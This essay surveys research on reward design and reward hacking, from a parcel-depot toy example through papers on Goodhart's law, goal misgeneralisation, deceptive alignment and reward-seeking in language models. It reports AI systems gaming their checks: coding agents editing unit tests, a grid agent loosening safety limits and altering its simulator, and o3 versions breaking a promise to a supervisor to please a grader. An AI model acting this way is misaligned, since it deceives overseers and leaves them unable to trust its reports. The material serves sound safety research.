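Samuelson and Swinkels warn against blaming every awkward desire on modern life. In their model, visible food would have tempted people in the ancestral environment too, and the temptation was useful on average.

The depot faces a similar problem if it buys electric vans that rarely benefit from a service. The one-day program will keep booking services as long as the bonus lasts. The manager can withdraw the bonus that afternoon, whereas natural selection needs many generations to change a taste. But the manager has to notice that the services are rarely useful, and the program's score won't show this.

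### Expecting one reward and receiving another

People who consider moving to California expect to be much happier there, but Schkade and Kahneman found in 1998 that Californians are no happier than other people. Psychologists call the value that guides a choice "decision utility" and the satisfaction that follows the choice "experienced utility". In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that a gap between the two may be useful to an agent whose satisfaction can vary only within a fixed range and that can't reliably tell small differences in satisfaction apart.

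As a simplified example, let satisfaction run from 0 to 1, and suppose a person can't detect differences smaller than 0.05. Lifetime fitness ranges from 0 to 100. If satisfaction rises evenly over that range, two options must differ by 5 units of fitness before the person reliably picks the better one. Now suppose an early choice turns out well, and only results from 60 to 80 remain possible. If satisfaction is rescaled to rise from 0 to 1 over those 20 units, the person can distinguish options 1 unit apart. But a result of 70, which corresponded to a satisfaction of 0.7 before the early choice, now brings only 0.5.

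After a bad early choice, the remaining range might be 20 to 40, and a result of 30 would also bring satisfaction of 0.5. Someone who foresaw this adjustment would have no reason to care about the early choice. Robson and Samuelson therefore conclude that selection favours people who do not anticipate it. In their full model the best scale is more extreme, and satisfaction jumps from its lowest level to its highest near the expected result. The model shows that failing to anticipate the adjustment could be useful. It is weaker as an explanation of the California finding, since people might simply be bad at forecasting their feelings.

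The method would be hard for a principal to use on a program that learns from repeated experience. A learner that averaged the later satisfaction after each early choice would get 0.5 for both choices and become indifferent between them.

### Should a reward say how to reach the goal?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. The service bonus, the bird's bonus for neglected actions and the reward for opening boxes all go against this advice.

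Singh and colleagues, who include Barto, still call it good cautionary advice for anyone who builds prior knowledge into a reward by guesswork. They found their own rewards through an extensive search that scored every candidate by how much food the agent ate. The search also shows how easily a guess could go wrong. Under some rewards, the agent kept both boxes open more often than it did under the best one, but then spent too little time eating.

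To run the search, the principal needs a measure of success that a computer can calculate, a good simulation of the environment, and the same learner that will later do the job. If the depot scored the candidate rewards by scans, the search would find whatever reward made the program best at collecting scans. So the principal has to solve the problem of stating its preferences before it starts on the optimal reward problem. An algorithm in Sorg's later work eases these requirements by adjusting the reward while the agent is running, but it still needs the principal's reward to measure improvement.

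A more cautious approach is to design rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looks for rewards that do this and are simple enough for people to check. Hand-made rewards for subgoals often change which policy is best. Devidze repeats an example from Sutton and Barto in which a robot rewarded for collecting rubbish creates more rubbish to collect.

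In one of Devidze's methods, a teacher observes the learner's current policy and chooses a new reward each round, so the reward can adapt as the learner improves. The teacher must already know the best policy, so a principal can't use this method if they are delegating because nobody knows that policy. In another of Devidze's methods, the agent has no teacher and designs extra rewards for itself, using the original reward and its own exploration.

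### Reward errors that help

Many developers now train language models by policy gradient, which makes outputs more likely if they score above the model's current average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that this method has a limit that a wrong reward can offset. In the simplest case, each output has an adjustable score $z_y$ that determines its probability $\pi(y)$, and training changes the score at the rate

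$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big]$$

where $r(y)$ is the output's reward and $V$ is the current average reward. An output that the model rarely produces improves its score slowly, however good it is.

Suppose a model can give a best, a mediocre or a bad answer, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The last two columns show how fast each score changes at the start, first with the true rewards and then with the mediocre answer's reward wrongly lowered to −1.

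| Answer | Initial probability | Rate with true rewards | Rate with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.19 | 0.273 | −0.004 |
| Bad | 0.80 | −0.290 | −0.016 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's score rises about 17 times as fast as the best answer's. In simulations with these three reward values, Shang and colleagues found that the model first converged on the mediocre answer. Progress then almost stopped, because nearly everything the model produced earned the average reward. With the error, the model moved directly towards the best answer.

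The delay under the true reward can provably be as long as one likes if the best answer is rare enough at the start. But the guaranteed ratio between the two training times grows very slowly. Making the best answer a million times rarer raises the ratio only about threefold. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact calculation of the average effect of each update, and answers with nothing in common. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning the mediocre answer may help with learning the best one.

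The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the model followed both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, either reward tended to work.

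The all-or-nothing reward works only if the agent has some early successes to learn from, so it would fail at the depot, where a month almost never passes without returned parcels. Shang and colleagues also found cases in which an agent quickly learned both instructions with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward, so the initial probabilities don't fully predict which reward will work.

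This makes it hard to judge a reward separately from the learner that will use it. Developers usually rate a reward model by how often it ranks the best of several answers first. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and devised a rating that does not count errors unlikely to do harm. Their rating usually predicted a language model's improvement better than the standard one did, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4.

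## How much is lost when the reward is slightly wrong?

A reward can agree with the principal's utility in everyday use and still produce a poor result once a learner maximises it. Suppose a program divides the depot's two hours of daily staff time between $x$ hours of loading parcels and $y$ hours of checking addresses, so $x + y = 2$. The manager's utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, because the first few minutes of either job do the most good. Loading is easy to record, so the program's reward is $x$.

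| Hours loading (the reward) | Hours checking | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.79 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.96 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

Suppose the staff have always loaded for between 0.2 hours and 1 hour. In that range more loading always means higher utility, so the manager could check the reward against every day on record and find no disagreement. The program increases loading to 2 hours and does no checking, which gives lower utility than any of those days. Most of the loss comes at the end. Moving from 1 hour of loading to 1.8 lowers utility by 0.21, and the last 0.2 hours lower it by another 0.37.

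A measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Researchers call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Past behaviour tests a proxy only on policies people have already used, but a learner moves to the policies with the highest reward, which may be ones nobody has tried.

A small error in the reward can completely change what the learner does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that is correct except for a modest reward on something useful only as a means. In a depot version, a van earns 1,000 for completing a contract that takes 100 days, an average of 10 a day. The designer knows that the van needs fuel and adds 50, a twentieth of the contract's reward, for each day it spends at the pump with a full tank. The van can now average 50 a day by never leaving the pump. The service bonus in the previous section helped a program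 that looked only one day ahead, but a program that plans over many months doesn't need such a bonus and can collect it indefinitely.

### When the reward leaves something out

The loss in the loading example has a limit because the staff can't spend less than zero hours checking addresses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when there is no limit. In their model the principal values several attributes of the world, and the robot's reward mentions only some of them. They assume the following:

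- Utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. The reward is continuous and rises with every attribute it mentions.
- Resources are limited. A continuous function $C$, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below 0.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot eventually pushes its reward as high as it can go.

For any level of utility, however low, their theorem states that the robot will eventually bring the principal down to that level or below, whichever attributes the reward mentions, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every number $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

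To see what the floor does, let $x$ be the depot's spending on deliveries and $y$ its cash reserve, with $x + y \le 2$. A negative reserve is a debt. Let utility be $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, which meets the compactness condition, and let the reward be $x$ alone. The best division is again (1, 1), with a utility of −0.74. The program spends everything it can borrow:

| Lowest possible reserve | Program's choice | Utility |
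|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | −1.14 |
| −3 | (5, −3) | −20.1 |
| −10 | (12, −10) | about −22,000 |

So the theorem does not imply that every omission is ruinous. If the bank refuses all credit, the loss is modest. If utility were just $x + y$, the compactness condition would fail, and moving money from the reserve to deliveries would not reduce utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition when utility and resource use are each sums over the attributes. This requires that the utility gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows and shrinks towards zero. The resources needed for another unit of any attribute must also stay above some fixed positive amount.

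They also simulate a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the reward includes only revenue and engagement quality. The designer's utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

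Economists had found the same difficulty in employment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, trace it to Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 analysis of workers with several tasks. Suppose a clerk at the depot is willing to work two hours and doesn't mind how they are divided between loading and checking. On a fixed wage, the clerk can spend an hour on each, as the manager asks, which gives a utility of 2. Any bonus for loading, however small, gives the clerk a reason to drop the checking, and utility falls to 1.41. When one task is hard to measure, it may therefore be best to pay no bonus for the other. Withholding the reward is less useful with a program that starts with no goal of its own, because the program then has nothing to learn from.

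### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

A principal might accept an incomplete reward if raising it could never lower utility. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

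$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never reverses the principal's preference between two policies, though it may treat them as equal when the principal prefers one.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable with respect to the owner's values, as long as the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. At worst, the robot increases its reward by cleaning one more counted room instead of the kitchen, which leaves the owner no worse off. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot would clean the attic rather than the other two rooms. Rounding the values can also make a reward hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each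 room is unhackable. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen.

The reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is no longer harmless when the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The reward gives them 0.5 and 0, but they are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner, so the reward ranks the worse policy higher.

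Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions, for any Markov rewards. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set rank all its policies in the same order. A set is open if slightly changing the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, gives another policy in the set. A reward is trivial if all the policies earn the same return. So if the principal's reward is non-trivial, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the principal does or be useless for choosing between them.

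Short versions of the theorem tend to leave out one of these cases. The paper's abstract mentions only constant rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) mentions only proxies that match the true reward up to scaling. Potential shaping adds terms to the reward that cancel along every path. The resulting reward is neither constant nor a multiple of the original, but it still ranks all policies correctly.

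The result still holds when only good policies are considered, because the set of all policies within some small distance of the best return contains an open set. It also holds for the set of nearly deterministic policies, for the same reason. With a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, unless all the policies visit the same situations and take the same actions equally often. But a principal who doesn't know the true reward can't tell whether a given proxy is one of these.

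The definition is very strict because it counts any reversal, however slight and however unlikely the learner is to come across the two policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that a policy that solved climate change would have a high utility and a low dishwashing reward, but a robot learning to wash dishes is not going to find it. They add that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking. They describe experiments in which Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five.

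### Comparing the learner with a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by the way designers choose one, which is usually by picturing ordinary behaviour and finding a number that goes up when things go well. For traffic, this might be average speed, because when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Let $\pi_0$ be a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour. A reward $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a correlation $r$ above zero over the situations and actions that occur under $\pi_0$. Reward hacking occurs if optimising $\tilde R$ produces a policy $\pi$ with

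$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi_0)$$

In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip road so that other vehicles could not join the motorway. Cars already on the motorway moved fast while the blocked vehicles waited.

The depot's scan log also fits this definition if the result of each trip counts as part of the situation and the base policy is always to take route A. On that route, 6 in 10 parcels are delivered and 7 in 10 are scanned. Every delivered parcel has a scan, so the correlation between scans and deliveries is about 0.80. Optimising for scans leads the van to take route B instead, and deliveries fall from 0.6 to 0.4 per trip. The high correlation did not predict this drop because it was based only on trips along route A.

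If the base policy had been to take route B every day, the same program would not count as hacking, because it would do no worse than that policy. A principal can therefore use the definition to decide whether to replace the existing policy with the learned one, but not to measure how far the learned policy falls short of the best one or how serious the damage is when hacking occurs. A policy that is one parcel worse than the base policy counts as hacking, and so does a policy that wrecks the van.

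Coding agents are a current example of this. Passing unit tests (automatic checks on the code) is good evidence that code works when a programmer has written it in the ordinary way, but an agent that can edit the tests can pass them without working code. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark scores. They cite *ImpossibleBench* (2026), in which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measure the tendency of large language models to exploit test cases.

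### Why low average error is not enough

Instead of choosing a proxy by hand, a principal can train a reward model and test it on fresh data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, explain that a model with low error on the data may still lead to a policy with large regret, measured in the true reward. This happens mainly because the learner changes its behaviour as it optimises, so it ends up in situations that were rare in the data.

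Suppose the depot has records of 1,000 trips: 495 on route A, 495 on route B and 10 on route C, where a washed-out bridge stops every parcel. The reward model predicts A and B perfectly but gives C a value of 1. Its average error is $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$ parcels per trip. The program takes route C every day and delivers nothing, a loss of 0.6 parcels per trip compared with route A.

A low enough average error does rule this out. To rank C above A, the model's errors on the two routes must add up to at least 0.6, and the average error is smallest when all of that error is on C. With C on 1% of trips, an average error below $0.01 \times 0.6 = 0.006$ makes the mistake impossible. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves a general result of this kind, that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But the error may have to be extremely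 low. If only one trip in 10,000 had used route C, the average error would have to be below 0.00006, and a principal who doesn't know which rare option is the dangerous one can't calculate the threshold.

The depot needs a few more labelled trips on route C. More trips on the ordinary routes would not help. The easiest way to find out that route C matters is to see which routes the program chooses.

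### Keeping the learner close to what works

The simplest remedy is to stop early. In the loading example, a program that starts at 0.2 hours leaves the manager better off than before if it stops anywhere short of 1.8. The manager needs other evidence of utility to know where this wide range ends, because the reward rises steadily throughout. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a principal who waits for the first sign of decline may stop too late.

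Another way is to penalise the learner for moving away from a trusted policy. Developers who train language models on human feedback already do this, usually with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and old models give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing occupancy measures instead, which give the share of time each policy spends in each situation taking each action. A driver who makes one wild turn in a thousand has almost the same action probabilities as a careful driver, but that turn can leave the car in a ditch for the rest of the day, making their occupancy measures very different.

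"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" measures the difference between a learned policy and a trusted one by the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, which grows quickly when the learned policy often does things that the trusted policy rarely does. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and language model training, penalising this divergence gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in action probabilities. In some of these environments, it was hard to find any penalty on action probabilities that prevented reward hacking and still allowed much improvement over the trusted policy.

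Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and optimise against every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. For each policy, they calculate the return under the worst of these rewards, and then choose the policy for which this is highest. They prove that the improvement over the trusted policy is at least

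$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the new policy's average proxy reward. Both rewards are scaled so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy. The guarantee requires that the true reward has the correlation $r$, and that the new policy does only things the trusted policy sometimes does.

If the trusted policy at the depot splits trips equally between the routes, it achieves 0.5 deliveries per trip, with a correlation of 0.5 between scans and deliveries. Moving to 60% of trips on route B raises the proxy slightly ($m = 0.05$) and makes $\chi^2 = 0.04$. The formula gives −0.14, which allows for a loss of up to 0.07 deliveries per trip (the true loss is 0.02). Every other change in the mix also gives a negative figure, so the method keeps the equal split. The correlation would have to be above about 0.97 for any move towards route B to give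 a positive figure. The depot avoids the fall to 0.4 deliveries per trip but also gives up the 0.6 available on route A, and it could not have learned from the scan log that route A was better.

In five simulated settings, Liu and colleagues' method produced policies with better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and with comparable true rewards. The better worst-case returns are less surprising because the test used the same kind of worst case that the method optimises. A more useful finding for practice is that the older method became more robust too when the network that estimates how far a policy has moved from the trusted one was trained more thoroughly. In several settings, this training also greatly reduced the time spent in situations that the trusted policy never reached.

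Choosing $r$ is still a problem. Liu and colleagues selected values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin by comparing worst-case returns. Laidlaw and colleagues had selected theirs by comparing true rewards, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. Fluri and colleagues prove that a learned reward with low error can still lead to high regret, even under the penalties commonly used in training language models.

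### Repairing the reward

All of these remedies leave the faulty reward in place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct it instead:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show people pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, and ask which is better.
3. Learn a correction to add to the original reward, so that the corrected reward agrees with the answers.
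4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

When an answer contradicts the original reward, the correction could either raise the better run's reward or lower the worse run's. The method favours lowering the worse run's reward, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for some behaviour. At the depot, people would compare runs on route B with runs from a policy that sometimes takes route A, and the correction would remove the reward for scanned parcels that came back.

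Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. In all four, the repaired reward led to better policies than the reference policy. After the first round of questions, no competing method, including those that learned a whole reward from preferences, did significantly better in any of them. The method still worked with a randomly initialised reference policy, which suggests that the reference mainly needs to provide a useful contrast.

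With longer training on the final corrected reward, performance held up in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The answers used to correct the reward came from a simulated judge that had access to the true reward and made random errors. A human evaluator who sees scans but not deliveries would make systematic errors, and the method would build them into the correction.

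If a round of questions leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is provably at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers about every possible pair of runs, and that these answers reflect how much each run falls short of the best possible actions. Even under these assumptions, the trained policy may not be very good, because the reference policy may not be.

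Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a principal who changes the reward while the robot is working. In the loading example, the manager could reward loading until an extra minute of either job is worth the same, which happens at one hour each, and then stop the program. With more attributes, they propose rewarding those that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and updating the list as the situation changes. If the robot also keeps every unmentioned attribute fixed, and the reward at each stage covers the most and least valuable attributes, the process converges to the principal's optimum. This result requires diminishing returns, a principal who can observe every attribute, and a robot that moves slowly enough for the principal to react and doesn't interfere with changes to the reward.

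### When does a wrong reward lead to catastrophe?

Most known cases of reward hacking do little harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) examines when a very capable agent would instead do great harm. Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, however the agent brought them about. In their model, the principal sends a fixed reward before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the best policy under that reward.

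They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that ignores both the environment and the principal's wishes will mostly be harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. They call the best value available to such an agent the contemporary value. An agent that knows the environment perfectly but pursues an arbitrary reward may change the world beyond recognition. The best expected value from optimising a reward chosen without any information is the primordial value, $\overline V$, which they take to be close to zero, with a standard deviation $\overline\sigma$. Performance is catastrophic below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between the primordial and contemporary values.

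Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the principal's preferences that a reward must carry for performance to reach the threshold:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \overline V + \overline\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. Roughly, $D$ grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and $1/p$ is the number of safe outcomes the principal must list before the agent is likely to find one it can reach.

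The bound depends heavily on the values assumed. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2 = 0.001$, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the reward must carry at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues reach impossible amounts by supposing that the principal might have to list millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes to specify. For a coding agent, they take a single outcome to be the entire record of its future inputs and logs.

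The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about an almost identical one. It also assumes that the principal's preferences are unrelated to what the agent can bring about. Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption by grouping outcomes into classes whose members all have the same value. They argue that the bound stays just as large if, for each class, the agent can reach either every outcome or none.

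Much of the argument depends on that condition, which seems too strong. For example, which outcomes in the class "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" are possible depends on the environment, but a capable agent could reach at least one of them almost anywhere. Then $p$ is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. Someone who shares the worry raised in the paper could reasonably reply that the hard part is describing such a class so that a very capable agent finds nothing terrible inside it, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

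Their own example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The designer could forbid each of these changes once somebody had thought of it, but might not think of all the others in advance.

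Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the reward carries, there is some reward and some limit on optimisation for which the agent does better than the contemporary value, as long as some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists but does not show how to find it. They regard having the principal keep correcting the reward as a promising approach, but their theorems do not cover it.

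The measure of catastrophe in that paper depends on what an agent with an arbitrary goal would do, which is itself a matter of dispute. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later proposed a measure that does not depend on any agent's abilities. The baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the expected return if the principal deploys no agent. The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with the principal's preferences. To make this exact, they use the distribution over courses of events that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance $V$ is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

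$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

In Minecraft, where a player may have spent months building a city, the simplest distributions fill the world with random blocks or only air. Either would erase the city, but both are far better than the worst case, which for a player who fears spiders might be a city of giant spiders. The definition thus measures how much of the existing good an agent undoes, and it fits an agent that is indifferent to the principal better than a worst-case measure would.

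They calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid in which a person has already moved close to a good square and will keep moving towards it. The baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the present position and 3.7 from expected progress, and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected return of 3.9 would undo half the benefit, so its performance would be 0.5-catastrophic. The definitions by Skalse and colleagues and by Laidlaw and colleagues provide no such scale. The new definition makes sense only when the baseline value is above the orthogonal value, and it does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

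Whether performance counts as catastrophic depends on the expected return, not on single runs. If an agent had a 90% chance of a return of 10 and a 10% chance of a return of 0, its expected return would be 9. That is above the baseline, so its performance would not count as catastrophic to any degree, even though one run in ten would wipe out everything the principal had gained. A principal whose utility function is correct would prefer this gamble to having no agent, because the utilities already reflect the principal's attitude to risk. A principal who would turn it down has assigned too high a utility to the outcome at 0.

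## What does the agent come to pursue after training?

Even a principal who sends exactly the right reward scores only what the agent does during training. Many policies can earn the same score during training and act differently afterwards. Suppose an agent will face 20 situations, each with one right action and one wrong one, and its training covers 10 of them. If it gets all 10 right by the end of training, it could have any of 1,024 policies ($2^{10}$), only one of which is right in all 20.

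These policies all earn the same reward, so which one the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm and on which patterns in the training situations are easiest to learn.

Suppose the depot trains a neural network to choose between a main road, a side road and a lane. The network reads the traffic reports and the depot's maintenance log every morning, earns a reward for each delivery that a customer confirms, and stops learning when training ends. Throughout training, the main road is the best route and the confirmations are accurate. The network could have learned any of these policies:

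| What the policy pursues | In training | The main road floods, and the side road is best | The side road is best, but a fault confirms every parcel sent down the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | Main road | Side road | Side road |
| Being on the main road | Main road | Main road | Main road |
| Confirmations | Main road | Side road | Lane |

The manager intended the network to pursue deliveries. Being on the main road is a correlate, something that went along with deliveries in training. Confirmations are the reward itself. ("Pursues" here only describes how the choices change with the circumstances.)

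A network that pursues the main road is a case of goal misgeneralisation. When the road floods, the network still plans its trips along it competently, but the parcels come back undelivered. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking, but the two need different remedies. The network that pursues the main road loses reward when its deliveries fail, so more training on the flooded road would correct it. A network that pursues confirmations gains reward from the fault, so more training would strengthen its preference for the lane.

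### A learned goal can differ from the reward

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They used the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that itself searches for good actions by some internal standard. Training selects the model for the reward it earns, but the model searches by its own standard, which may match the reward only during training. They used "outer alignment" for the match between the reward and the designer's intentions, and "inner alignment" for the match between the model's standard and the reward.

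They also described deceptive alignment, in which a model might behave well in training only to prevent training from changing its goal. The model must care about results beyond the current round of training, know that training will change it if it performs badly, and expect that threat to end at some point. In 2019 this was a theoretical argument without a real example.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simpler failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The reward was correct throughout. Moving the coin around in a few per cent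 of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. This is a small change to training, but the designer first has to notice that the coin is always at the right-hand end.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem, although the training reward had not favoured colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in over 250 environments unlike those in training. They found that salient features drive what agents pursue in new environments. In a simple game, a designer could use this finding to predict what an agent will pursue by checking what stands out whenever the reward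 arrives. This is harder for a language model, because nobody can list everything that stands out in millions of documents and tasks.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) criticised a different assumption, that a trained agent will want reward. In the policy-gradient method described earlier, the reward determines how much more or less likely an output becomes. The model need not receive the reward or represent it. If trips on the main road earn reward, training strengthens whatever calculations led the network to choose the main road. Those calculations might concern traffic, signposts or anything else useful. Turner concluded that agents will not come to value reward above all else by default.

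Turner is right that agents trained with reward do not automatically pursue it. But the argument does not establish how often they will, because training can strengthen calculations about reward like any others. The CoinRun agent could not represent a grader, the process that scores its actions. Large language models are trained on a lot of text about graders, and some models now reason about them while they work.

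### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what models believe about their graders. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

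Putting the grader's preference in the prompt sometimes reveals reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a version of OpenAI's o3 model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, did so and wrote code in the style users preferred.

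The researchers therefore taught the models new beliefs by further training, in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers. In one collection, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In another, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each collection.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

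If the copies differ in the direction the grader prefers, the model favours the grader. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so they gave the models no behaviour to imitate.

Each collection needs two parties with opposite preferences because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. A model that learned only about the grader might likewise assume that users shared the grader's preferences.

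Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. This suggests that changes between versions of a model are more informative than a single score. It doesn't discredit the method, because the original model already leaned toward the grader and the training to please users had worked least well.

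They then tested four successive versions of o3 from one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and the fictional law. Preferences among the other three parties changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short problems but smaller and less certain on some longer ones.

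One task tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted tasks finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
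|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

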